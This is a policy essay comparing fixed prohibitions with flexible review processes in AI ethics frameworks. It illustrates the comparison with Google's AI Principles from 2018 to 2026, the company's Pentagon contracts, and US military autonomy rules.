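# Fixed Prohibitions and Flexible Processes in AI Ethics Frameworks

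## Fixed lines, open standards and review processes

AI ethics frameworks are documents in which companies, armed forces and governments set out how they mean to build, buy and use artificial intelligence. A typical framework contains general principles, such as fairness, transparency and human control, and a procedure for applying them. In *AI ethics and the limits of code(s)* (2019), Mulgan noted that one inventory already held more than 80 frameworks by September 2019. Some frameworks also prohibit particular uses, but many prohibit none and leave each decision to the people who run the procedure. Critics suspect that this flexibility tends to displace firm limits. Defenders reply that only a flexible process can keep up with the technology. Much of the disagreement depends on how the rules are worded, so it helps to compare several versions of a rule for a single use.

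Suppose a city wants to govern how its police use live face recognition in the street. The system compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist and alerts an officer to any match.

The city could write, "Police may not use live face recognition in a public street." This is a fixed line, a limit that no approval under the framework can lift. Campaigners usually call it a "red line". The drafters set it before anyone has proposed a camera. A police chief with a good reason for an exception has to get the text changed.

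Or it could add "unless a judge authorises a search for a named person suspected of a violent crime", which would make it a conditional limit. The drafters still decide which reasons justify an exception, and the judge decides only whether the facts of a request fit. Fixed lines and conditional limits are both substantive limits, meaning provisions that rule out a use, a capability or an outcome, either absolutely or under stated conditions.

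A looser text would set an open standard by allowing live face recognition "only where necessary and proportionate". The drafters would leave most of the decision to the commander planning an operation, who must work out what those words require in that case. A court may later reach a different conclusion.

Finally, the city could require the police to assess the effect on privacy, consult an ethics panel and obtain the deputy chief's approval. This process requirement sets out who must do what before the cameras are installed, but doesn't determine whether they should be installed. The police could find a grave risk to privacy, hear the panel object, and still comply if they went ahead with the deputy chief's approval.

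Frameworks mix these forms in practice, and one clause can change what kind of rule another clause is. The most common example is the waiver, a named official's permission to skip a requirement. A "ban" that the deputy chief can waive is really a conditional limit, because the banned act is allowed if the deputy chief consents.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers debated this choice long before anyone wrote an AI ethics framework, mostly using the terms "rule" and "standard". A motorway limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards.

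Someone has to work out what the right conduct is, and the costs depend on when they do it. With a rule, the lawmaker does most of this work once, in advance. With a standard, each person does it when deciding how to act, and the adjudicator does it again when judging what happened. If a rule costs *D* more than a standard to write but saves *a* each time it is applied, it is cheaper overall once it has been applied more than *D*/*a* times. A police force that puts cameras out every week would soon exceed that number, but a laboratory facing a question that may never come up again might not.

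Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to act on a rule if they can easily find out what it means for their plans, and that a standard guides them less if its meaning is settled only later. He separated the question of when a rule's content is settled from how detailed it is. A rule can be one blunt sentence or include ten pages of exceptions, as long as its drafters settle the content beforehand. The usual objection to fixed lines in AI frameworks, that they prohibit harmless conduct, is therefore partly an objection to blunt drafting, and a limit that applies only under stated conditions may answer it.

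In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) applied the debate between rules and principles to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They argued that rules give developers more certainty and make compliance easier to verify, but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles let a regulator act before anyone knows what good conduct looks like, but they also shift responsibility towards developers, which can leave gaps in accountability. They recommended starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor compliance, and moving towards rules over time. They acknowledged that this advice rests on assumptions, including that regulators have too little expertise to write detailed rules, and that someone who rejects those assumptions might want more rules from the start.

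They recommend turning open standards into fixed limits as frameworks mature, whereas critics fear that flexibility will displace limits. Framework texts should therefore gain limits over time if the recommendation is followed, and lose them if the critics are right.

### Regulating the plan

A company's ethics review resembles management-based regulation, which regulators were already using in slaughterhouses and chemical plants when Coglianese and Lazer (2003) described it in *Management-Based Regulation*. They divided an organisation's work into planning, acting and output. Government can control the acting by prescribing a technology, or the output by prescribing a result. Management-based regulation controls the planning by requiring firms to analyse their own risks and write internal rules for reducing them. Coglianese and Lazer thought this most promising where government cannot cheaply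 measure the result and where firms differ too much for one method to suit them all.

Their main example is food safety. Under rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, a meat plant must identify the hazards at every stage of processing, choose the points where it can control them, set its own critical limit for each point, monitor it and keep records. Massachusetts required only planning from heavy users of toxic chemicals. They had to write a reduction plan and get a state-authorised planner to certify it, but they did not have to carry it out, and the public could not read it.

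The results were encouraging. *Salmonella* in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, and illness from seven bacteria that the government tracks fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. Massachusetts firms cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41 percent between 1990 and 1999. These before-and-after figures do not control for other causes, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledged, and several neighbouring states without comparable programmes also had better-than-average declines in toxic emissions.

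In-depth reviews of 47 meat and poultry plants in 2000–01, however, found significant violations at 44, and in 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete. Food and Drug Administration inspectors visited each fish processor once a year, but about half the time the product line they had picked was not running, so they read the paperwork instead. Coglianese and Lazer also noted that a firm can use the expertise that helps it find hidden hazards to conceal them. Vague criteria make it easier for inspectors to start siding with the firm, and private auditors have a reason to be lenient when the firm chooses and pays them.

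All of this concerns planning that a government requires and inspects, even if only lightly. A company that reviews its own AI projects under its own policy usually has no government inspector, so even the moderately good results from food safety may not carry over to AI.

### The case for each side

Coglianese and Crum (2025) make the fullest recent argument for flexibility in AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They consider fixed regulatory barriers, or guardrails, unrealistic for AI. The technology is too heterogeneous, according to *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), a Society for Risk Analysis press release on their paper. They prefer a leash, which allows movement, but they acknowledge that it protects bystanders only while somebody keeps a firm grip on it. Their proposal therefore depends on who holds the leash.

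Mulgan, then writing for the British innovation foundation Nesta, had a more philosophical reason for distrusting codes. Principles such as autonomy, justice and transparency often conflict, and people resolve the conflict by working through particular cases. He argued that good discussions produce a kind of formula, in which a use is acceptable under certain constraints and a certain overseer, and everyone agrees to reconsider if a stated trigger is reached. Because the constraints and the trigger are written down in advance, the formula is closer to a conditional limit than to case-by-case discretion.

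The most obvious advantage of a fixed line is that people can plan around it. An engineer knows before starting work that a prohibited project will not ship. Fixed lines are also harder to get past quietly. Under case-by-case review, a sponsor with a deadline and a signed contract needs to persuade only one panel about one project, and the panel's members may work for the same boss. To get past a fixed line, the sponsor must argue for changing the text for everybody. This protection is limited, because whoever wrote the line can usually delete it, and a company can rewrite its own policy quickly.

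Even supporters of fixed lines want to use them selectively. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Stuart Russell and other members of an advisory council, proposes that a red line should be clear, apply everywhere and prohibit only what is obviously unacceptable. Several of the council's own examples do not meet these criteria. "No advising on weapons of mass destruction", for instance, is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows and intends. The council also distinguishes bans on what people do with AI from bans on what AI systems do. Governments focus more on what people do. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found prohibitions on uses nearly four times as often as prohibitions on capabilities.

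Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, noted that prohibition is ordinary in product safety. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts in 1988 after only a few deaths. They also argued that an AI impact assessment has no real effect unless it can end in a "no go". That seems right, but it supports giving reviewers a veto at least as much as it supports bans.

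Fixed lines prohibit some worthwhile uses and miss some close substitutes for what they ban. In the street camera example, a ban on "live" recognition also stops a search for a lost child. But it does not cover police who run recognition on footage two minutes old, even if the software is fast enough for that to serve the same purpose.

### A worked example

Suppose a city must choose between banning live face recognition and having a panel review each proposal. It receives 25 proposals, 10 of which would do harm, but nobody can be sure beforehand which ones. A ban blocks all 25. The panel blocks 8 of the harmful proposals, misses the other 2, and wrongly blocks 3 of the 15 harmless ones. Let h be the harm from one harmful deployment and b the loss from blocking one harmless project.

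The ban results in a loss of 15b and the review in a loss of 2h + 3b, so the ban is better when h exceeds 6b. The city should choose the ban if a harmful deployment is ten times as bad as a lost opportunity, and the review if it is four times as bad.

Now suppose the mayor wants the cameras installed before an election, and under that pressure the panel stops only 4 of the harmful proposals and misses 6. Its total loss rises to 6h + 3b, so the ban is better once h exceeds 2b. If the city thinks such pressure is as likely as not, it should expect 4 misses on average, and the ban is better once h exceeds 3b.

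Sponsors may also evade a ban by calling the system a trial or running it on slightly delayed footage. If some harmful projects get through this way while the sponsors of harmless ones obey, each evasion adds h to the total loss under the ban.

| Harmful projects that evade the ban | Ban beats a sound panel (2 misses) when | Ban beats a pressured panel (6 misses) when |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | h > 6b | h > 2b |
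| 1 | h > 12b | h > 2.4b |
| 3 | never | h > 4b |

If as many harmful projects evade the ban as get past the panel, the ban is worse than the panel at every value of h, because it still blocks 12 more harmless projects.

The mix of proposals matters as much as the panel's skill. If 20 of the 25 proposals are harmful and the sound panel's success rates stay the same, the ban is better whenever h exceeds b. Fixed lines suit categories in which nearly every use is bad. A carefully drafted conditional limit can also do better than both the ban and the panel. With the original mix, if the limit's exceptions let through 9 harmless projects and 1 harmful one, the total loss is h + 6b, which is lower than under either alternative whenever h is between 3b and 9b.

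The theory therefore does not establish which approach is better. That depends on how far pressure weakens reviewers and how easily people get around bans, and settling those factual questions requires looking at the record of actual frameworks.

### Replacement

Testing the suspicion that flexible processes drive out firm limits requires a narrow definition of replacement. Replacement means removing a substantive limit from a draft or a text in force and putting an open standard or a process requirement in its place. Showing it requires an earlier version of the text that contains the limit and a later version that has the standard or process requirement instead. For example, the city would be replacing a limit if it struck out its street ban and wrote in the ethics panel.

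Two other situations look similar to replacement. In the first, an organisation adds a process but keeps the limit in force. American meat plants write hazard plans, for example, but they still break the rules if they ship contaminated food. In the second, the framework never contained a limit. Critics may be right to call such a framework weak, but it has not replaced a limit with anything. Counting every principles-only document as a replacement would make the suspicion that limits are being replaced true by definition. Deleting a limit without putting anything in its place is not replacement either, although it may loosen the text more.

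Replacement is also different from ethics washing, the charge that an organisation adopts ethical commitments to look responsible or avoid regulation but doesn't let them constrain its conduct. Mulgan came close to this charge when he wrote that a code nobody can apply is "no more than signalling". Offers of self-regulation meet the same distrust. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, said he would "much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries" for AI. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* answered that digital platforms had asked for the same freedom for 20 years, and pointed to the loss of privacy and the spread of lies that followed. The charge of ethics washing concerns both motive and effect. Effects are sometimes documented but motives rarely are, and the two don't always match. An organisation may sincerely adopt a framework that changes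 nothing, or cynically adopt one that ends up constraining it because employees and journalists start quoting it back.

### Four questions

Effects are easier to trace if one puts the same questions to every framework:

1. What is off limits?
2. Who can waive or amend the limit?
3. Who would detect a breach?
4. Which deployment decision changed because of it?

The second question covers two powers. A waiver exempts one project without changing the text, while an amendment moves the limit for everyone. It matters a good deal whether the person holding either power also wants the deployment. The third question is about the detection mechanism, a named way for someone to notice that a limit has been broken, such as a public register or an outside audit. A mechanism can exist on paper and detect very little, as with the fish inspectors who read files beside an idle production line.

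The fourth question, whether a framework affects deployment decisions, is the hardest to answer. A deployment decision is a decision to build, sell, release, use, restrict or withdraw an AI system, and the best evidence is a decision that the framework changed. This evidence is easier to find for reviews, because a refusal produces a document. A fixed line that works may leave no record, because nobody proposes what it rules out. A count of refusals will therefore tend to understate the effect of fixed lines.

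The well-known cases are also not a random sample. Frameworks become famous when employees protest, reporters obtain a draft or a government quarrels with a supplier, and a company that deletes a promise gets more coverage than one that keeps it. Organisations that want credit for a refusal may publicise it themselves. Such cases can show that replacement happens and how it comes about, but not how often, and a lopsided tally among them would be weak evidence about the many frameworks that nobody has fought over.

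## Google's AI Principles from 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, and in 2025 it deleted the list. The 2018 and 2025 versions of its principles are both public, and reporters have documented several of the company's military decisions from before and after the deletion. This record makes it possible to examine whether an open-ended text replaced a firm limit and whether the change affected what the company sold.

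The list grew out of a staff protest over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's part in it, and dozens resigned the next month, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google then announced that it would not renew the contract. About a week later, on 7 June, it published its AI principles, according to SpaceWar's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). Google's decision to leave Maven therefore came from employee pressure and preceded the principles, which were a promise about later work.

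### The 2018 list

Google set out seven objectives, including social benefit, safety and accountability to people. It then named four kinds of application that it would not "design or deploy":

1. technologies "that cause or are likely to cause overall harm";
2. weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone else to do so;
3. surveillance technologies "violating internationally accepted norms";
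4. technologies whose purpose "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The entry on overall harm appeared under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", but it allowed Google to go ahead despite a material risk of harm if the company believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. This made it more of an open standard than a ban, and Google would apply that standard to itself.

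The entry on weapons came closest to a fixed prohibition. The published text gave no official the power to approve a weapon, and Google added that it was "not developing AI for use in weapons". A missile guidance system was prohibited whatever a reviewer thought of its merits. But for projects that were not themselves weapons, applying the phrase "principal purpose" took a lot of judgement. Software that recognises lorries in aerial video can help a relief agency count them or help an air force bomb them, and whoever decides which purpose is the principal one also decides whether the prohibition applies. The words "or implementation" limit that discretion, because they make the actual use count as well as the intended one.

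The surveillance and human rights entries were open-ended standards phrased as prohibitions. Google didn't specify which norms it meant or who would interpret them, and governments disagree about what surveillance is acceptable. The human rights entry also depended on a technology's purpose, so it did not obviously cover an ordinary product that a customer used to violate someone's rights.

The rest of the document was flexible from the start. Google would evaluate likely uses by their primary purpose, whether the technology was unique or generally available, the scale of its impact, and whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or building a custom one. It would also keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google gave no outside body responsibility for detecting breaches, and it could amend the text at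 any time.

### The 2025 text

Google removed its list of excluded uses on 4 February 2025. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, identified the missing passage from screenshots of the earlier page. Google's *AI Principles* now has no such list and three headings: "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment" and "Collaborative progress, together".

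| 2018 principles | 2025 principles |
|---|---|
| No technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Google develops and deploys AI where likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
| No weapons or other technologies chiefly for injuring people | No counterpart |
| No surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No counterpart, apart from a general commitment to promote privacy and security |
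| No technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms to align AI with international law and human rights |
| "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |

The test for overall harm hardly changed, because it had always involved weighing benefits against risks. The clause on international law is the clearest example of a prohibition turning into a process. In 2018 Google said it would not build a technology whose purpose contravened principles of international law. In 2025 it committed to implementing "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its AI with those principles, "user goals" and "social responsibility". Google did not rank these aims, and a military user's goals could easily conflict with the other two.

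This meets the definition of replacement because Google removed a limit on weapons that was in force and replaced the list with open standards and process requirements. Much of this was already there in 2018, however, including the weighing of benefits and a promise of appropriate human control. For weapons, Google mostly deleted the limit and kept the flexible provisions alongside it. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC, cites a WIRED report that "vague language" had replaced the old commitments. That description is fair, although three of the four old commitments were also fairly vague.

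Google explained the change in a blog post, *Responsible AI*. It wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, as widespread as mobile phones, and that the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published common frameworks that companies could use. Google also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". It believed that democracies should lead, and that companies sharing democratic values should help to create AI that "supports national security". Google said it would keep assessing whether benefits substantially outweighed risks, and would consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on widely available technology.

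Most of these reasons don't explain why a ban on weapons had become unworkable. The point about general-purpose technology comes closest, because it is hard to identify the principal purpose of a model that can do almost anything. But that is a reason to redraft the ban around particular uses, which the 2018 wording had already begun to do with the word "implementation". Google noted that its product policies and terms of use still prohibited some uses, and gave illegal use as its example, but a ban on illegal use adds little to what the law already requires of customers.

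Two weeks later Senator Markey's office (2025) published a letter to Pichai objecting to the reversal of "a key promise". At a town hall at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, employees asked how defence work fitted the principles. Leaders answered that every project goes through a structured review covering safety, accountability and privacy, according to HRKatha. An employee with the same worry could have cited the ban on weapons in the old text.

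### Contracts signed while the list stood

Between 2018 and 2025 the list had some influence on what Google sold, but outsiders can confirm little of it. In October 2018 the company declined to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth $10 billion. A spokesperson quoted in Fox Business's *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* said that Google "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles" and that parts of the work fell outside its government certifications. Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract* reported that the company would have competed for portions of the contract if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers, according to Google. Since Google lacked the certifications to do the whole job, it had good reason not to bid for a single-supplier contract, so it is hard to tell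 how much the principles contributed.

In December 2022 Google won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, the $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. Google's list of prohibitions had not changed since 2018, but the Pentagon was now willing to divide the work. This suggests that the commercial obstacles to JEDI had mattered more than the ethical one.

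Google had also won Project Nimbus in 2021, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel's government that it shared with Amazon. It maintained that the work was not aimed at "military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". The digital rights group EFF (2024) challenged the contract under the surveillance clause in a letter of September 2024, citing public reports of how Israeli military officials viewed Google's cloud and AI. OECD's *Project Nimbus* (2024) collects press reports, including one that Google itself had worried the contract could enable human rights violations. If that report is accurate, Google saw the risk and went ahead, which the 2018 wording permitted as long as Google judged that the contract did not violate the norms it mentioned or serve a purpose it prohibited.

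In a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a former employee alleged that Google had breached its principles outright. The Washington Post described the complaint in *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026). According to documents attached to the complaint, someone using an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud division in July 2024 to help make Gemini, its main AI model, more reliable at identifying drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video, and staff made suggestions and ran internal tests. The former employee argued that Google had misled investors by contradicting AI policies it had included in federal filings.

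Google denied any violation. Its spokesperson said that staff had given standard help-desk information, and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, too little for any "meaningful" use. The first point is reasonable, since answering a question may not amount to deploying a weapon. The point about spending is odder, because the ban on weapons had no minimum quantity, whereas scale was one of the factors Google had listed for weighing uses in general. If the reply reflects how the company read its principles internally, it was treating even its firmest prohibition as a matter of degree.

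Nobody outside Google could have noticed the support request. It became public because a person with access to the documents gave them to a regulator. The same person told The Washington Post that Google's internal ethics review was "robust" on many other projects, but that "the opposite was true" for Israel and Gaza.

### The drone-swarm contest

A year after the deletion, Google withdrew from a weapons project. The Pentagon was offering a $100 million prize for technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice, turning a word such as "left" into a digital instruction. Google's proposal was among the successful submissions, but on 11 February 2026, a few weeks after submitting it, the company told the government that it would take no further part. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that the decision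 followed an internal ethics review, citing records that mentioned the review.

Google's official reason for stopping its drone swarm work was a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson later said that the company wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

This is the best evidence in Google's history for the flexible approach. Without a published ban on weapons, reviewers still seem to have stopped a project that had a sponsor, a prize and early success. The evidence is not conclusive, because the records Bloomberg described show that the review came before the withdrawal, not that it caused it. The Next Web went further and treated the project as one the review "could not approve", which may be right. Companies usually like to take credit for ethical refusals, and Google's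 reluctance to do so makes it less likely that the withdrawal was for show. But because Google stayed silent, the refusal set no public precedent, and the next team that wants to enter such a contest can't tell whether the objection was to weapons, to autonomy, or to this particular proposal.

Anthropic, which was then defending contractual red lines in a dispute with the Pentagon, submitted a proposal to the same contest, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Google withdrew, even though it had deleted its list of prohibitions. Two companies are too few to prove much, but a reader who knew only their published texts would probably have expected the opposite.

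### The classified Gemini agreement

Google had held a Pentagon contract for AI prototypes since July 2025, when the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Google and three competitors (CDAO, 2025). OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026) recorded press reports from mid-April 2026 that Google was negotiating safeguards into a further deal for classified work. Google signed the deal on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal amended Google's existing contract and gave the Pentagon access to its models through an API, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to them. Classified networks handle work that includes mission planning and weapons targeting.

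The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". A Pentagon memo of January 2026 had called for lawful-use clauses of this kind, and OpenAI and xAI had already accepted them. The main safeguard is a sentence, reproduced by CGTN (2026), about two uses: domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons, which here include the selection of targets. The parties agree that the system is "not intended for, and should not be used for" either of them. The sentence ends with the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control".

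Each part of that sentence is weaker than it first appears. "Not intended for" describes the parties' intentions without forbidding anything. "Should not" is advisory, and a drafter who wanted a prohibition would normally write "shall not" or "may not". The closing phrase leaves any remaining restriction open to interpretation, because it permits autonomous weapons with "appropriate" oversight and the reported wording does not define "appropriate". It is also unclear whether the phrase applies to surveillance. If it does, the sentence would permit mass surveillance of Americans with appropriate oversight.

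*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to experts, the sentence puts the Pentagon under no enforceable obligation. This matters most for surveillance. Legal experts also told Nolan that US authorities can already buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to an AI system, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. Because that use would be lawful, the permission would cover it, and the only language against it would be a "should not".

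Two further terms limit Google's control. Google has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). 9to5Google reported that it must also "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters" when the government asks. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI read this as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

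So the agreement rules out only unlawful uses, and the customer can have the technical barriers to lawful uses adjusted. Google also has little ability to detect unlawful uses, because the networks are cut off from the internet and it can't see what users ask the model or what they do with its answers.

On the day of the signing, more than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, sent Pichai a letter urging Google to "reject any classified workloads". Otherwise, they argued, harmful uses could occur without their knowledge or any power to stop them. Their proposed fixed line was unusually practical because Google always knows whether it has agreed to serve a classified network, even though it can't observe whether an officer on that network uses Gemini to pick targets.

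Google replied that offering API access to its commercial models, on industry-standard terms, was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". It said it remained committed to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". Value the Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in an internal memo that the company had "proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days". He did not confirm the contract existed. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called its safeguards "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

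The work has kept expanding since then. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with eight companies, including Google. That July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a letter to the Pentagon that it had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform that the Pentagon launched with Gemini in December 2025, grew from 80,000 users to 1.5 million a day by June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). The Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT at the end of August, so Google is no longer the platform's only supplier (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

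A Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts in June, according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). Two researchers' departures from Google DeepMind drew attention in October, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026). There is no public sign that any of these departures changed the agreement.

In September, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported on more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept had obtained through a lawsuit. An amended OpenAI contract has a section on "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The Google papers have no such section, but they also don't include the April amendment, which the government had not yet handed over. They therefore don't show what oversight the classified deal provides.

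### What the old list would have forbidden

The 2018 list would probably have ruled out the drone-swarm project, at least if the drones were to carry weapons, because Google would have been building a custom system to direct an attack. Google's review apparently led to the same result without the list, so deleting it may have made no difference in this case.

It is harder to judge whether the list would have ruled out the Gemini agreement. A general-purpose model is not a weapon, and its principal purpose is not to injure people. Google had signed large government cloud contracts on much the same reasoning while the list was in force, and could have argued that selling API access was no different. But a target-selection system built on Gemini would be an "implementation" that directly facilitates injury. Because selecting targets can be lawful in war, Google could not comfortably have licensed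 Gemini for every lawful purpose under the list. It would have had to negotiate a real exclusion, read its principles very narrowly, or turn down the contract.

The surveillance clause would also have made a difference, because its standard was international norms, whereas the 2026 agreement's standard is what the government may lawfully do. Buying Americans' data in bulk and analysing it with AI could be lawful and still violate international norms. However, Google would still have had no way of finding out that this was happening.

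### Politics, competition and wording

Loose wording helps to explain how Google could sign Nimbus and the Pentagon's cloud contract before 2025 without changing the list. It explains the deletion less well. If Google could have kept interpreting the weapons prohibition loosely forever, it had little reason to remove it and accept the bad publicity. The prohibition must have been causing problems for the company, perhaps lost sales, or perhaps just complaints like the one about investors.

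OpenAI's history is also evidence that the wording was not the main cause. Biddle recalled that until about 2024, OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses outright. That ban was much blunter than Google's "principal purpose or implementation" wording, yet OpenAI dropped it a year before Google dropped its list.

Politics and competition fit the timing better. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that Google revised its principles weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. By April 2026, the Pentagon had responded to Anthropic's rejection of the lawful-use language by labelling the company a supply-chain risk and telling Pentagon contractors to stop using its products. Google's rivals were also ready to take any work it declined. Palantir took over the Maven work when Google let its contract expire, and after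 October 2023 a Google employee warned colleagues that Israel's defence ministry might turn to Amazon if they did not approve its requests for more AI capacity.

Employees, who had forced the 2018 decision, also had less power by 2026. About 4,000 signed the Maven petition, while roughly 1,000 had signed the 2026 letter by early May. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had reduced workers' leverage, and that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, making it harder to organise. Google fired more than 50 workers in April 2024 after sit-ins over Nimbus, according to a group representing them.

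The framework's form mattered mainly because it determined who could amend it. Google wrote the list alone and could delete it without notice or anyone else's consent, and more precise wording would not have changed that.

Politics alone doesn't explain Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest, because the Pentagon was pressing its suppliers hard at the time. The most likely explanation is that reviewers could still stop a project when Google had little to lose. Google gave up a chance at part of a $100 million prize by leaving the contest, whereas refusing the classified agreement could have put its whole relationship with the Pentagon at risk. If DeepMind's leaders were right that every project goes through the review, then the April agreement went through it and passed.

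## Pentagon, British and NATO rules on military AI

Since 2012, the Pentagon's rules have required weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The loosest phrase in Google's classified agreement, "without appropriate human oversight and control", resembles this wording. The Pentagon applies ethical principles to all military AI and requires senior review of certain weapons, but it has never banned autonomous weapons. Britain and NATO take a similar approach. In 2026, the Pentagon's leaders wanted to adopt AI much faster and had to decide what to do with these rules.

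### The five principles of 2020

The Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), its directive on autonomous weapons, reproduces them. In short, they are:

1. Responsible: staff use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
2. Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
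3. Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data.
4. Reliable: each system has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
5. Governable: staff can detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it.

None of the five principles forbids a particular use. A team writing software to schedule lorry repairs follows the same principles as a team building a drone that hunts soldiers, and a carefully engineered drone could satisfy all five. The governability principle comes closest to a prohibition, because a system that nobody could switch off would fail it, but it restricts how engineers build a system and not how commanders use it. Under the directive, the Pentagon's research and AI offices must work out "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles, which had none when the Secretary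 adopted them.

### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's safety rule for autonomous weapons it expects to build, dates from November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, approved the current version in January 2023. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the directive is meant to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that commanders did not intend to hit.

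Under the directive, who selects the target matters most. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A homing missile fired at a particular ship is semi-autonomous even though nobody steers it.

Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that the directive does not define. In 2016, American diplomats described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service explained that the phrase does not require manual control. A person could assess an area, decide to launch a weapon there, and leave it to find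 its own targets.

The directive sets out who must approve a weapon that works without a human in the loop. It does not require a human in the loop, but officials sometimes describe it as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), one official said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

That approval comes in two stages. Before formal development, an autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the weapon will operate only within the area and time its commanders intend, or else stop or ask for instructions. Before the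 armed forces field the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials review test results, training and a completed legal review. If engineers later make a substantial change to the weapon's algorithms or intended targets, the weapon needs both approvals again.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review:

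- semi-autonomous weapons;
- systems that defend bases, or vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attack, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire at objects and not at people;
- systems that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, on the same conditions;
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

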